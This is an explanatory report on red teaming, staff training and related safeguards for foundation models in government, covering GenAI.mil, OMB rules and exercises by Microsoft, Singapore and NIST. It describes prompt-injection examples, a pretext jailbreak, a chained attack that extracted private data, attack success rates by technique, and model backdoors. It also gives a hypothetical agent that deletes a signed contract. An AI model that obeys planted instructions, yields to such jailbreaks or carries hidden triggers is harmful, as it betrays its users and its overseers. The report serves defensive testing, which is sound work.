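# Red teaming and staff training as layers of defence for foundation models in government

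## How governments use foundation models and what can go wrong

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. The language model behind an office assistant is a familiar example. Governments now buy access to these models for very large numbers of end users, meaning public servants, soldiers and contractors who use an AI tool at work but did not build or configure it.

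Agencies rely on several safeguards when they use foundation models. One is red teaming, a structured attempt to make a system fail, in which people or programs act as attackers or ordinary users. Another is training for the staff who will use the tool. Agencies use both alongside older security practices. Cyber hygiene covers routine measures such as access control, patching (installing security fixes), logging and approved software. Incident response is the planned work of detecting, containing, investigating, reporting and recovering from a security or safety failure. Each of these can serve as a layer of defence, one of several safeguards arranged so that a failure that gets past one may be stopped by another.

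Staff mostly use the tools for routine office work. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists five common uses: answering research questions, summarising documents, writing first drafts, transcribing or summarising meetings, and revising text. In August 2026, Graham (2026) reported in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* that a chat with an AI platform does not automatically create a federal record. It may become one once an official relies on the output in a decision or shares it with colleagues, and an error in a first draft can spread in the same ways.

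### The scale of use

GenAI.mil is the US Defense Department's portal to commercial AI models. The department opened it in December 2025 to about 3 million service members, civilians and contractors. Over 1.6 million of them had used it by 23 June 2026, according to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, put the total at 1.7 million and estimated that about half a million people use generative AI nearly every day. His figure for the start of the second Trump administration was roughly 80,000.

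That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number, which it attributed to a senior Pentagon official. That number is hard to reconcile with Mazol's total of 1.7 million, since a platform cannot have more users in one week than it has had in total. The two officials may have counted different things, or one may have used an old total. The 1.7 million figure is safer for now.

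Counting users can also overstate how much they use a tool. The General Services Administration, which handles buildings and purchasing for the federal government, studied the logs of its chat tool for the five weeks after launch, from 21 March to 25 April 2025. In that time, 3,959 employees, about 35% of staff, tried the tool, but the median user typed only six prompts. Only about 2% of staff used it daily, and 82% of users never switched from the default model, so the agency's choice of default determined which model most of them used.

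Across the rest of the federal government, agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The count leaves out defence and intelligence and covers many kinds of AI besides chat assistants. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting, which NASA gave as the reason its count rose from 18 uses to 425.

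A September 2026 executive order directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though it does not require changes to existing regulations or contracts. The Pentagon has since renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes.

### The parts of a deployment

A typical government deployment has five parts: a supplier's model, the agency's instructions to it, a search over internal documents, a set of access permissions, and the user. Different people are usually responsible for each part, which is one reason failures can occur that no office takes responsibility for.

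The supplier builds and updates the model. Staff using the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal can choose among Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok; ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. All three have cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest authorisation for systems holding non-public, sensitive but unclassified data. This clearance concerns data protection and is not evidence that the models' answers are correct.

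The agency adds its own instructions, which the software places before every conversation. For example, the agency might instruct the model to answer only from departmental policy or to decline requests for legal advice. On GenAI.mil, staff can do some of this set-up themselves, because the ChatGPT version there offers "custom GPTs", which are saved configurations for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms.

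The supplier's training data did not include the agency's private files, so a search program has to supply them. In this process, called retrieval-augmented generation, the program finds passages that seem to match the user's question and adds them to the model's input. In June 2026 the Pentagon moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool that holds more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into GenAI.mil. The Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, draws on a much narrower collection of approved processes and system guidance, as MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports. Answers can also draw on the public web. Gemini on GenAI.mil launched with a feature that checks answers against cached Google search results, and BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members worried that outside web content could corrupt the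 answers.

The model receives the agency's instructions, the retrieved passages and the user's question all as text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. This causes several of the failures described below.

Access permissions determine which files the search can open for a given person. Security staff aim for least privilege, which means that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. Old shared drives often allow more access than that, and poor search used to make the problem hard to notice. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials present GenAI.mil as a way to draw insights from repositories that staff previously could not use effectively. This is a benefit, but it also exposes any folder whose permissions nobody had checked.

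The user writes the question and decides what to do with the answer. The constant danger is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own knowledge or other evidence should lead them to correct it.

Some deployments also include agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools, such as sending email or changing files, as well as writing text. Harper cites an official's count of 100,000 agents that staff had created on GenAI.mil by the spring of 2026, and by June CDAO wrote of hundreds of thousands. The gains can be large. An Army captain told a conference that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. But a clerk who builds an agent is no longer quite an end user in the sense above, because the clerk has made design decisions, probably without a designer's training.

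### The main failures

A hallucination is false content that a model states as fact. For example, a model drafting a report to Congress might cite an audit that never took place. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials promoting GenAI.mil for this kind of work. In the survey that GSA ran alongside its log study, inaccurate content and poor output quality tied as the most common barriers to using the tool it studied more, at 33% each.

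Staff can also disclose data through public tools outside the agency's system. If a personnel officer pastes a grievance file into a free consumer chatbot to shorten it, the file ends up on a company's servers under terms the agency never negotiated. *GenAI en EU public administrations* (2026), a report by the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, drew on 31 interviews across eight administrations and found that civil servants often experiment with commercial tools outside official channels. The report calls this "shadow AI" and credits it with productivity gains, which helps explain why a ban alone may not end it.

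An assistant can expose sensitive internal files without any outsider being involved. For example, a clerk might ask the approved assistant about next year's travel budget and get an answer that quotes a draft list of redundancies, because someone had left the list in a folder open to the whole department. A subtler leak can happen even when every file is stored correctly. At the conference that MeriTalk covered, Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example in which an assistant has proper access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans. It could combine them into a forecast of which units will struggle over the next 60 days. No one would have classified that forecast, because no single document contained it.

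Prompt injection is text placed in a document, email or web page that an AI system reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a caseworker asks an AI system to summarise an applicant's letter. The letter ends with a line in white type on a white background that tells any AI system to describe the application as complete and recommend approval, and the summary does so. The caseworker has not been careless and may never see the line.

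A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. The attacker is the user. For example, an assistant might refuse an employee's request for an email that imitates the payroll office and collects passwords, then write it when the employee says it is for a security course. Testers usually report results for jailbreaks and prompt injections as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their stated goal.

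An agent can take an unwanted action because it misinterprets an instruction or because someone attacks it. For example, an agent told to clear duplicates from a shared folder might delete the only signed copy of a contract. If the same agent can also read incoming mail, an attack that would otherwise only produce a bad summary could cause a data breach, because an instruction injected into an email could make the agent send files to outsiders.

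"Yes" in the table means that one of the four measures could plausibly stop the failure or most of its harm. These entries are judgements based on how each measure works, and no one has measured the effects for each pairing of measure and failure.

| Failure | Where it enters | Red teaming | Training | Cyber hygiene | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model's answer, then the user who accepts it | Partly: finds the tasks where errors cluster | Yes: users check claims against sources | Little | Partly: corrects a document already in circulation |
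| Disclosure to a public tool | The user, outside the agency's system | Little: the tool is not the agency's to test | Yes: users know what they may paste and where | Yes: blocks unapproved tools | Partly: limits harm but may not retrieve the data |
| Oversharing of internal files | Permissions and document search | Yes: testers with a junior account look for restricted files | Partly: file owners set access correctly | Yes: least privilege | Partly: logs identify who saw what |
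| Prompt injection | A document, email or web page that the system reads | Yes: finds weak points before launch | Little: the user often cannot see the text | Yes: narrows what a hijacked system can reach | Partly: cuts off the source and traces the spread |
| Jailbreak | The user's own input | Yes: finds weak safeguards | Little against a determined user | Partly: logging and access control | Partly: suspends the account |
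| Unwanted action by an agent | The agent's tools and permissions | Yes: trial runs on a copy of the system | Partly: users review steps before approving them | Yes: least privilege and backups | Yes: stops the agent and restores files |

Red teaming prevents harm only if someone fixes the problems the testers find. It can also miss the risk of employees disclosing information to public chatbots, because an agency may test only its own assistant. Prompt injection is a difficult case for an approach that relies mainly on staff training.

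### What US policy requires

The central US document is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum but retained some of its approach. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the two to a shared origin and notes that both set minimum risk practices for agencies.

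Those practices apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, their safety, their access to services or certain other interests, such as critical infrastructure. For such uses OMB requires the following, among other things:

- Testing: before deployment, the agency tests the AI in ways that reflect expected real-world outcomes and prepares a plan to reduce the risks. If it has no access to the code, model or data, it must find another method, such as querying the service and observing the outputs.
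- Training: operators get sufficient and periodic training, specific to the system and its use, in how to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks.
- Monitoring: the agency keeps testing after launch, with periodic human review where feasible, to catch harm to performance or security and changes in the system or its setting.
- Human oversight: people can intervene and someone is accountable, with a fail-safe where practicable.

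An agency that rents a foundation model normally queries the service and observes what comes back. Red teaming fits that description, though OMB never mentions red teaming by name.

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to comply or safely stop the use. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. Results were mixed at the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, while NASA's inventory listed only one such use, with monitoring still in progress and no completed independent review, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

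OMB's memorandum was still in force in late August 2026, when the government's personnel office (OPM) issued its interpretation. The memorandum presumes that AI used in hiring is high-impact if it is a principal basis for the decision, so the classification depends heavily on what "principal basis" means. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's view that tools that support the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the category.

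Most drafting and summarising with everyday assistants therefore falls outside the minimum practices. OMB still says agencies should write a policy on acceptable use of generative AI and expects all staff to have basic knowledge of responsible use, but these expectations are less strict. Congress has placed separate training duties on the Pentagon through its annual defence act. OMB's definition of risk also excludes the privacy, security and confidentiality of data that users put into a model, which is the main concern in the grievance-file example. In March 2026, Congress's audit office found that OMB's guidance fully addressed two of the ten privacy challenges identified by the office's expert panel, according to *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026). The memorandum does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, so it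 will probably not apply to the frontier models that the Pentagon plans to put on its secret and top-secret networks.

### Test, train, or limit the damage

People who accept all of this still disagree about where the next month of effort should go. Some would test the system, because a flaw in a shared assistant affects everyone who uses it, and so does the fix. That makes an hour of a skilled tester's time very valuable on a platform with 1.7 million users.

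Others would train staff first, because only the user knows whether a cited audit exists or whether the file on the screen is sensitive, and no one else is present when they open a consumer chatbot.

Supporters of the third position want to limit the damage. They assume that some attacks will succeed and some tired employees will approve the wrong thing, so they would restrict what any account or agent can access, keep good logs, and practise switching the system off.

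Few people hold only one of these positions, and OMB asks for testing, training, monitoring and fail-safes together. The dispute is about how far to rely on each measure. For instance, an agency has to decide whether a clean red-team report is enough to let an assistant read the whole shared drive, or whether a completed training course is enough to let a clerk's AI agent send email without a second person's approval.

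## The case for red teaming, and how an exercise is organised

A supplier tests its model before selling it, but without the agency's documents, permissions, tasks or adversaries. Supporters of red teaming give this as the main reason for an agency to attack its own assistant, set up exactly as staff will use it. Suppose a benefits office gives caseworkers an assistant that summarises claimants' letters and searches the office's files. The supplier may have checked that the model refuses to help build a weapon, but it cannot have checked whether a junior caseworker can get the assistant to quote from a fraud investigation, because that depends on folder permissions the supplier has never seen.

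Government laboratories that test models before release can also miss risks. The UK's AI Security Institute gets early access to some of the most capable models, but some risks surface only once companies and agencies are using a system, according to *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, a GovInsider interview with Peter Wallich. Wallich used to manage AI risk at the institute and was giving his own views.

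*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had run on over 100 products by October 2024. Several concern the difference between a model and the system around it. Two applications built on the same model can have quite different weaknesses. An attack that works on the model by itself may fail in the product, and a test of the model alone will miss flaws in the filters, databases and other software.

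In one operation, the team got a system to reveal its internal functions, used a planted instruction to make it write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private user data. In another, an outdated video-processing component let an attacker reach internal resources by uploading a crafted file. This was an ordinary software vulnerability, and the service's owners fixed it by updating the component and isolating it from the network.

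An agency that rents its model can do useful testing through the same chat window its staff use. Researchers often compute attacks from a model's internal numbers, which a customer normally cannot see, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often work just as well. They recommend starting with these because real attackers are more likely to use them.

Microsoft sells many of the products it tested, and its team chose which cases to describe. The paper does not count the flaws the team found or fixed. The paper's examples are good evidence that such flaws exist, but weak evidence of how common they are.

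Supporters also want red teaming to find failures that need no attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone seeks it out. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes a case close to that of a government office assistant. The technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank entered its staff-benefits chatbot in a Singapore testing programme, expecting a routine check. When testers asked in Thai about shares, the chatbot named specific securities in what a reader could take for investment advice. This was a failure because the chatbot was meant to explain insurance cover and perks. A general-purpose model might reasonably discuss shares, so a supplier testing the model alone would have had no reason to look for the problem.

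For the same reason, a good benchmark score is not enough. A benchmark puts a fixed set of test questions to every model, which makes it useful for comparing them, but it measures only harms that somebody has already defined. Red teamers can follow up a strange answer and discover a problem that nobody had listed, although this takes much more human effort.

None of this guarantees security. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the work of securing an AI system will never be complete, and they aim to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

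### Setting up the exercise

An exercise needs a question that a test can answer, such as whether a caseworker with ordinary access can get the assistant to disclose a fraud file. Asking whether the assistant is safe is too broad. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. Testers can narrow that list by considering what the system can do and how it is used. A small model that cannot read encoded text does not need tests with encoded attacks, and a tool that summarises patient records deserves more attention than a creative-writing aid built on the same model.

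An agency with dozens of assistants also has to decide which to test first. Wallich points to what security researchers call the "lethal trifecta": access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted inputs and the ability to take actions across systems. The benefits assistant already reads private files and letters from strangers. If the office also lets it send email, it should be among the first to be tested.

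The organisers then record exactly what they are testing: the model version, the agency's instructions, the search settings, the document collection, the permissions and any tools. The results apply to that combination. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the organisers should ask it to keep the same version throughout the test, or should at least record the date of every session.

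Testers need written authorisation before the first attack. It names the testers, the systems they may attack and the dates, and it should include the supplier's permission, because the supplier's terms may forbid attacks on its service. The testers also need rules of engagement. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran an exercise with more than 80 testers in January 2026. The organisers told them how far they could use AI tools and forbade brute-force guessing and attempts to overload the service, according to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026).

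Testers should normally work on a copy of the system that holds invented records. It helps to plant a marked item, such as a fictional fraud file containing a unique phrase, where the test account should not be able to reach it. If the phrase appears in an answer, a leak has clearly occurred. IMDA used this method and gave each tester a different phrase so that nobody could score by copying a colleague. However, a copy may be tidier than the real shared drive, and the agency most needs to check the real drive's messy permissions. One remedy is to reproduce the real folder structure and permissions and fill the folders with invented files.

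Stopping rules state when testers must halt and whom they must call. Sensible triggers include real personal data appearing, a live public service slowing down, an agent acting outside the test copy, and signs of an earlier break-in by a real intruder. At that point the exercise becomes an incident, and the security team takes over. Testers also need permission to stop for their own wellbeing. Microsoft's team warns that the work can expose people to a lot of disturbing content, and it recommends mental health support and a way to take a break from the work.

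A threat model describes who might cause the failure, what access they have and what they want. Microsoft's version has five parts: the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The actor can be hostile or an ordinary user. For the benefits assistant, the organisers might choose three:

- An outsider: a claimant who has no account but whose letter the assistant reads. The testers write letters with hidden instructions and check whether they change the summary.
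- An insider: a caseworker who wants to look up a neighbour's file. The testers log in with a junior account and try to get past its limits.
- An ordinary user's mistake: a tired caseworker who asks a vague question and pastes the answer into a decision letter. The testers ask the questions real staff ask, typos included, and check the answers against the rules.

A team that tests only the hostile claimant may report a strong result while the assistant gives wrong advice about a deadline every day.

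### Recording and judging failures

Testers should log every input and output, along with the time, the account, the passages the search retrieved and any action the system took. Without the retrieved passages, an engineer cannot tell whether a wrong answer came from the model or from an outdated policy document. The log also needs protection, because it records which attacks work.

One attempt proves little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary of the January exercise, reports that an app protected its data in one instance and disclosed it in another. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, a single attempt has a 95% chance of missing it, while 50 attempts have about a 92% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Even if all 50 attempts fail, the true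 success rate of the attack could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times when it tested an image generator for gender bias.

The team should agree on what counts as a failure before it begins, or people will be tempted to redefine failure once they see the results. Checking for a planted phrase gives a yes-or-no answer, but bad advice, unfairness and offensive content require judgement. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that these are harder to grade than ordinary security flaws because testers may not know how likely the harmful answer is, why the prompt produced it, or whether other people would consider it harmful.

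Severity is judged separately, and a reasonable scale would be based on how bad the consequence is, how many people it could affect, how much skill or access is needed to cause it, and whether staff would notice in time. A leak that any employee can cause with one question would rank above one that takes an expert a week.

Testers need to judge both whether an agent completed its task and how it handled data along the way. The Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes gave agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and office work. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026), agents could complete a task and still mishandle the data. A tester who checked only whether the customer got the right reply would have passed those agents.

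### Fixing, retesting and accepting what remains

At Microsoft the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the staff to fix them. Different parts of a government deployment usually have different owners, so each finding needs one named owner and a deadline. For a leaked fraud file, the best fix is probably to correct the folder's permissions. Telling the assistant never to mention fraud files is quicker, but the assistant can still open the file.

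Retesting should cover the original attack, close variants of it, and normal tasks. Variants matter because a fix may block one wording but not another. Normal tasks show whether the fix has made the assistant useless, for instance by making it refuse every question containing the word "fraud". Microsoft calls repeated rounds of testing and repair "break-fix cycles" and used them on its Phi-3 models. Because a repair can introduce new risks, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that having attackers and defenders work together continuously may be more effective than a single round.

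Some risk will remain. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted text can produce any output, and that it will disclose any private information in its input. Someone with authority over the service therefore has to decide whether the benefit justifies the remaining risk. That person's career should not depend on the launch date. A useful sign-off records what the team tested and did not test, which findings remain open, which limits the agency has placed on the system, and when the approval expires.

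Changes to the system can make the approval out of date. A new model version, an added document collection, a changed permission or a new tool should each trigger at least a partial retest. The addition of two more suppliers' models to GenAI.mil in August 2026 is one such change. How often to retest a system that has not visibly changed is less settled. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* reports no consensus on how often to repeat benchmarks and recommends that the Pentagon study the question. Keeping every successful attack as an automatic test makes frequent checks less work, but these tests will catch only the return of old problems.

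### Choosing the testers

Security specialists are the natural choice for attacks that combine several weaknesses, like the one that led Microsoft's team from internal functions to private data. But they may not notice that a medical summary has left out a dangerous drug interaction. Microsoft's team called in outside experts when neither it nor a grading model could assess an answer. The team found that models can reliably grade simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

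Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue for a larger and more varied group in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. They respond to the criticism that in-house teams know too much about the product, favour the developer's own categories of harm and draw on too narrow a range of people. They add that standard lists of harms are often too general to guide a test in a particular place. A public exercise brings in people who know local norms and can help smaller firms that could not afford their own red team. Several of the paper's authors work for Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises such exercises, so they are advocates as well as observers.

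Automated tools generate attacks and score the responses, often using other language models. Microsoft released its own tool, PyRIT, as open-source software. Such tools help most with repetitive work that people don't want to do, such as sending the same prompt 50 times. Bullwinkel and colleagues say PyRIT moved their team away from fully manual testing, but they still rely on people to set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm.

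The ratings below are judgements based on how each type of team works.

| Team | Cost | Coverage | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security specialists | High per person, but few people | Deep on technical weaknesses and attacks with several steps; may miss errors of substance | Good: a small group that the agency can vet |
| Domain experts | Mostly time away from their normal jobs | Strong on wrong, unfair or dangerous answers in their field; thin on technical attacks | Good if they already work for the agency |
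| Crowd | Cheap per attempt, expensive to brief and grade | Broad range of languages, habits and phrasings; uneven depth | Poor, unless every member comes from inside the organisation |
| Automated tools | Cheap per attempt after set-up | Very many variants of known attacks; weak on new kinds of harm | Good on the agency's own machines; weaker if an outside service writes or scores the attacks |

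Using a crowd of volunteers can cost more than it seems to, because somebody has to grade the findings they quickly produce. For the benefits assistant, a small team of two security specialists and a few experienced caseworkers, with a tool to repeat what they find, would probably make more sense. The office could hire the specialists from an outside AI testing firm. Singapore has begun to help buyers judge such firms through an accreditation programme, which its digital minister announced on 18 May 2026 (AI Verify Foundation, 2026).

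### What government exercises have found

Humane Intelligence helped run four government-linked exercises that took place in 2024 or were reported soon afterwards. We can therefore learn more about one organiser's approach from them than we could from exercises run by four separate teams.

The US Defense Department's pilot in military medicine drew its crowd of testers from inside the organisation. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three well-known language models in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. In DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’*, a spokesperson said the findings included demographic bias but disclosed little more. The organisers hid the models' names from participants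 to prevent prejudice, and the department did not publish them afterwards. Participants wrote fictional cases, which kept patient records out of the test.

The published figure of about four findings per participant does not show how many findings were serious, how many were duplicates or how many attempts it took to get them. A hospital commander could not use it to decide whether either tool was fit for a ward. The department planned instead to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers, and to write a playbook for other parts of the department. Perez reported for MeriTalk that Matthew Johnson, who led the work, described the pilot as a pathfinder for producing test data and checking possible fixes. That description seems fair, since the test was done before either tool was in service.

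The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, opened part of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) pilot to the public. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join the online exercise in September and October 2024, and 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant produce factual errors or nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. The spoiler task was a harmless way to test whether a system can withhold information, much as an office assistant must withhold a redundancy list.

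Kennedy and colleagues say that the participants attacked three language models. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, count seven applications from five organisations in the whole pilot. The two figures could both be correct, since several applications can share a model and the public event may have covered only some of the applications.

NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out model testing to confirm that a system does what it is supposed to do, red teaming to put it under stress, and field testing to see what happens in regular use. Comparing results from all three helps to put a red-team finding in proportion, because harmful advice that only determined testers can extract is a different problem from bad advice that a meal planner gives to ordinary users.

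Humane Intelligence and an undisclosed US government partner then recruited testers from the top 30 scorers in the public exercise for an in-person event on 24–26 October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. Four model owners had submitted models or applications, with capabilities that included document search and text-to-video generation. Two teams of testers tried to produce failures in six risk categories. They also assessed whether the NIST risk list behind those categories was a useful guide to red teaming, which they were well placed to judge after working from it. Kennedy and colleagues describe the design of both US events but give no count of findings, so their claim that the approach produces meaningful results is hard to check from the paper.

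Singapore published much more. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a test of four models for cultural bias. In November 2024, 54 experts from nine Asian countries, most of them specialists in language and culture, took part in person, and 308 people joined online the following month. The organisers told the experts to write like ordinary users and gave them examples of acceptable and unacceptable prompts. Each tester flagged answers that seemed biased, and trained annotators decided whether to accept each flag.

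| Part of the exercise | Answers flagged | Accepted by annotators | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |

IMDA calls the in-person percentages "success rates", but they measure how often annotators agreed with testers. They exclude attempts that nobody flagged, so they cannot show how often a model gives a biased answer. The scoring also shaped another headline result, that 86% of accepted in-person cases took only one prompt, because testers earned three points for succeeding with one prompt and only one point for using three.

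IMDA found annotation the hardest part of the project, and its experience with it is probably what other governments will find most useful. Annotators struggled with a forced choice between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some would have preferred a scale. Some prompts pushed the model to choose between two groups. Early observations suggested that the model might pick whichever group was mentioned first, which organisers could check by reversing the order.

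In 2026 IMDA moved from models to applications and from bias to data leaks. Testers from 14 countries had three hours to extract hidden phrases from seven simulated apps, once in English and once in a regional language. Everyone solved at least one challenge in each language, but only six people solved all of them. IMDA calculated the following rates from the total number of attempts:

| General type of attack | English | Regional languages |
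|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose of a request in wording the app understands poorly | 48% | 59% |
| Changing the form of the text so that filters do not recognise it | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority, manners or local custom | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as a task that overrides the app's rules | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concluded that regional-language apps were more vulnerable to most types of attack. The figures support this strongly for altered text and less strongly for disguised requests. The gap for overriding tasks is only one point, and appeals to authority or custom worked better in English. The absolute rates are weak evidence about real government systems, because the organisers built the apps as solvable puzzles and used only two underlying models, each with about 27 billion parameters. Testers also faced the same seven puzzles in both languages, so a trick learned in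 one could help in the other.

Microsoft had more reassuring results when it tested a Phi-3.5 model in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Safety training done only in English carried over surprisingly well. The difference may come from how much text a model has to learn from in each language. Safeguards in Chinese also held up relatively well in Singapore's 2024 test, while one tester in 2026 needed over an hour and 58 techniques to break an app in English but broke it almost immediately in Khmer. An agency should test in every language its staff and the public will use, starting with the less common ones.

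### Proposals for government-led red teams

Two recent proposals would give governments a larger role at different points in a model's life. The first, a Federation of American Scientists memo, proposes that the Pentagon red-team models before buying them. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit of the department's central AI office, would do the work. The memo argues that suppliers are unlikely to reproduce the military's mission context, its classified threat models or the unusual cases its experts know about. Testing before purchase also helps because a buyer has more influence over a supplier before signing the contract, though the memo does not dwell on this. But the model will not yet have its final instructions, documents and permissions, so this test cannot replace one on the finished system.

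Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose testing the companies that build the models. They worry that a foreign intelligence service or a disloyal employee could tamper with a model during training, for example by adding a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. An agency that can only send prompts and read replies is unlikely to find the trigger, so the benefits office's exercise would be almost no help against this threat, however well it was run.

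Banerjee and Aarne cite as a precedent Eligible Receiver 97, a classified US exercise in 1997. A team from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure, and showed that existing defences were inadequate. Banerjee and Aarne credit the exercise with starting the reforms that led to US Cyber Command.

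Intelligence agencies would try to break into the developer's training data and computer systems, while specialist firms would assume that a break-in had succeeded and try to corrupt a model. The exercise would separate these tasks because few people are expert in both. The firms would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose advantages each round, which would show how much protection it takes to detect and stop them. The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in its second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

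The firms would attack a replica, because corrupting a real training run could waste millions of dollars, but Banerjee and Aarne are not sure that a replica is realistic enough. They also do not know how to test data poisoning in the earliest stage of training. Later training might erase the effect, and if it did not, the company might have to start training again.

The results would be classified so that they could not guide real attackers, and participating companies would share anonymised lessons. But the proposal does not explain how a civilian department would learn that the model behind its own assistant had performed badly. The official accepting the remaining risk would need at least a warning, even if the details stayed secret.

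## The case for training the staff who use the tools

An agency that rents an office assistant can red-team the system, correct folder permissions and rewrite its own instructions, but it cannot change the underlying model, whose output will still sometimes include false claims presented as fact. Supporters of training argue that staff can catch errors that were missed earlier, because they know what the task is, see the answer and decide what to do with it. For example, a caseworker can tell that a draft letter gives a claimant the wrong appeal deadline, while software without the case details probably cannot.

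Training can also cover staff use of public chatbots, which tests of the agency's own assistant miss. A new model can make red-team results out of date, but staff trained to open a cited document before relying on it can do so with any model.

### How the risk fell on users in Australia

Lamchek and Trieu (2026), in *Risk Regulation of Generative AI*, studied a trial of Microsoft Copilot in the Australian government. Copilot is an assistant inside Microsoft's office software that can search the internal files its user has permission to open. In May and June 2024 the researchers interviewed 14 people at two large government units, each made up of several agencies. Thirteen of them used Copilot, ten managed risks and four set AI policy, so most had more than one role.

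The agencies turned to Copilot partly because many public servants had already experimented with ChatGPT, and OpenAI could use what they typed into the free version to train its models. The Department of Home Affairs banned ChatGPT, while most agencies told staff to keep confidential information out of such tools. With Copilot, the agencies relied on Microsoft's promise to keep each agency's data within that agency's own part of Microsoft's cloud and not to train its models on the data without permission.

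Risk managers could not inspect Copilot's internals for faults or modify it. They tested whether it would work with their own systems, which also gave them a chance to find badly secured documents. They then concentrated on the risks of using it and made users mainly responsible for those risks. No interviewee discussed a safeguard that would bind anyone else in the supply chain, such as the model's developer.

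In its July 2023 interim guidance on public AI tools, the federal government told staff to review every answer for appropriateness and accuracy, and required people to make the final decisions. Staff could also consider marking documents that contained AI-generated information. During the trial, users checked Copilot's answers partly by following the links to internal documents listed at the end, which could show that an answer relied on an outdated document. They could check a meeting summary against the recording, though one interviewee wished Copilot would show where in the recording each point came from.

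Most interviewees considered misinformation a low risk that they could easily manage, because they used Copilot for things they could check, such as summaries of their own meetings. That is reasonable for those tasks, but one agency had also experimented with using Copilot for a first pass over job applicants' CVs. A manager who reads only the results may never notice a good candidate whom Copilot undersold. Few people marked their AI-assisted work, and one interviewee said that doing so was "not a good look".

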